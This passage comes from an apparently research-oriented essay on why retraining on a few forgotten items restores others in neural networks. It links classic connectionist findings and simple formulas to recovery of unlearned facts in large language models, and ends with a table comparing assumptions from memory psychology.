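In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) taught a network 100 random pairs of patterns, then disrupted its memory of them by teaching it five new pairs. When they retrained it on some of the old pairs, its memory of the others improved too. Early in retraining, the others improved almost as much as the retrained ones, even when the network was retrained on only 10 pairs. Because the pairs were random, learning one should not have helped the network guess another.

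The overlap that causes interference also causes this recovery. Suppose that two old items and one new item have keys of length 1, and that the cosine between any two of the keys is ρ. Learning the new item shifts the weights by an amount d along its key, which changes the response to each old item by dρ. Relearning the first old item cancels its own error by shifting the weights back along its key. That also cancels part of the error on the second, leaving

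dρ − dρ · ρ = dρ(1 − ρ)

If ρ is 0, the new item causes no error on the old items, and relearning one of them does not improve the other. If ρ is 0.5, the new item causes an error of 0.5d on each old item, and relearning one halves the error on the other.

Hinton and Plaut considered random damage to the weights as well. In a network with a single linear output, let θ be the angle between the inputs for two items. The average benefit of a little retraining on one item for the other, as a share of the benefit from retraining the other directly, works out as

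cos θ · (1 − 2θ/π)

This is zero when the inputs are at right angles and positive otherwise. At 60 degrees it is about 0.17. When the network retrains on many items at once, their small benefits can add up.

Atkins and Murre (1998), in *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models*, distinguished this recovery from generalization, in which relearning some items improves performance on items the network never learned. Networks with a hidden layer showed recovery without generalization. How much they recovered depended on how far the weights had moved back towards the values they had after the original learning. Deeb and Roger's relearning test depends on the same distinction.

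Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, proved that such recovery is more likely than not in linear networks with random inputs and random damage. It becomes almost certain as the network grows, if the numbers of items grow in proportion. They also proved that learning entirely new items restores less than relearning old ones. Stone and two colleagues had earlier found the effect in people who learned the positions of letters on an unusual keyboard. Relearning some of the forgotten positions brought back others. But Stone and Jupp note that not every human study has found the effect.

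Their mathematics also shows a limit of the comparison with large models. In a linear network with n weights, relearning n₂ items removes, on average, n₂/n of the error on the other items. Relearning 50 items in a network with 100 weights therefore removes half of that error on average. Deeb and Roger retrained a model with about eight billion weights on 628 facts. The formula predicts almost no recovery in that case, but the recovery rate was at least 88%.

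Random damage is therefore a poor model of unlearning. A few hundred facts could restore the rest only if unlearning had changed something that many of the facts share. This agrees with Xiang and colleagues, who found that reversing one general direction in the activations brought back much of the lost knowledge. No one has tested whether facts learned in several contexts share more in this way, and so return more easily.

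### The assumptions compared

| Assumption about memory | Counterpart in a network | Does the evidence support the match? |
|---|---|---|
| Varied learning makes a memory available from more cues | Training on several wordings helps the network answer in new ones | Mostly, though repetition and batch size also matter |
| The extra cues still work after removal | Routes outside the forget set survive unlearning | Often for distant languages, less for related ones, and uncertain for paraphrases |
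| Extinction suppresses a response without erasing it | Unlearning stops an answer but leaves the knowledge in the weights | Yes, for many current methods |
| Extinction in several places reduces renewal | A broader forget set leaves less knowledge elsewhere | Mostly, though some of the loss may be general damage |
| Learning in several places increases renewal | Facts learned in several contexts return more easily after unlearning | Some support from languages, but no test with repetition held fixed |
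| Recall depends on the match between learning and retrieval cues | Questions that resemble the training texts recover more | Yes for behavior, but experiments on attention don't show where facts are stored |
| Each episode leaves its own trace | Each context has its own part of the stored fact | Partly, since contexts also share weights |
| Varied episodes merge into a general memory | Contexts share one record of the fact | Partly, since each language also seems to have its own part |
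| New learning disrupts old learning through overlap | Unlearning one fact damages others | Yes |
| Relearning some items restores others | Retraining on some forgotten facts brings back the rest | Yes, but random damage can't explain how much returns in large models |
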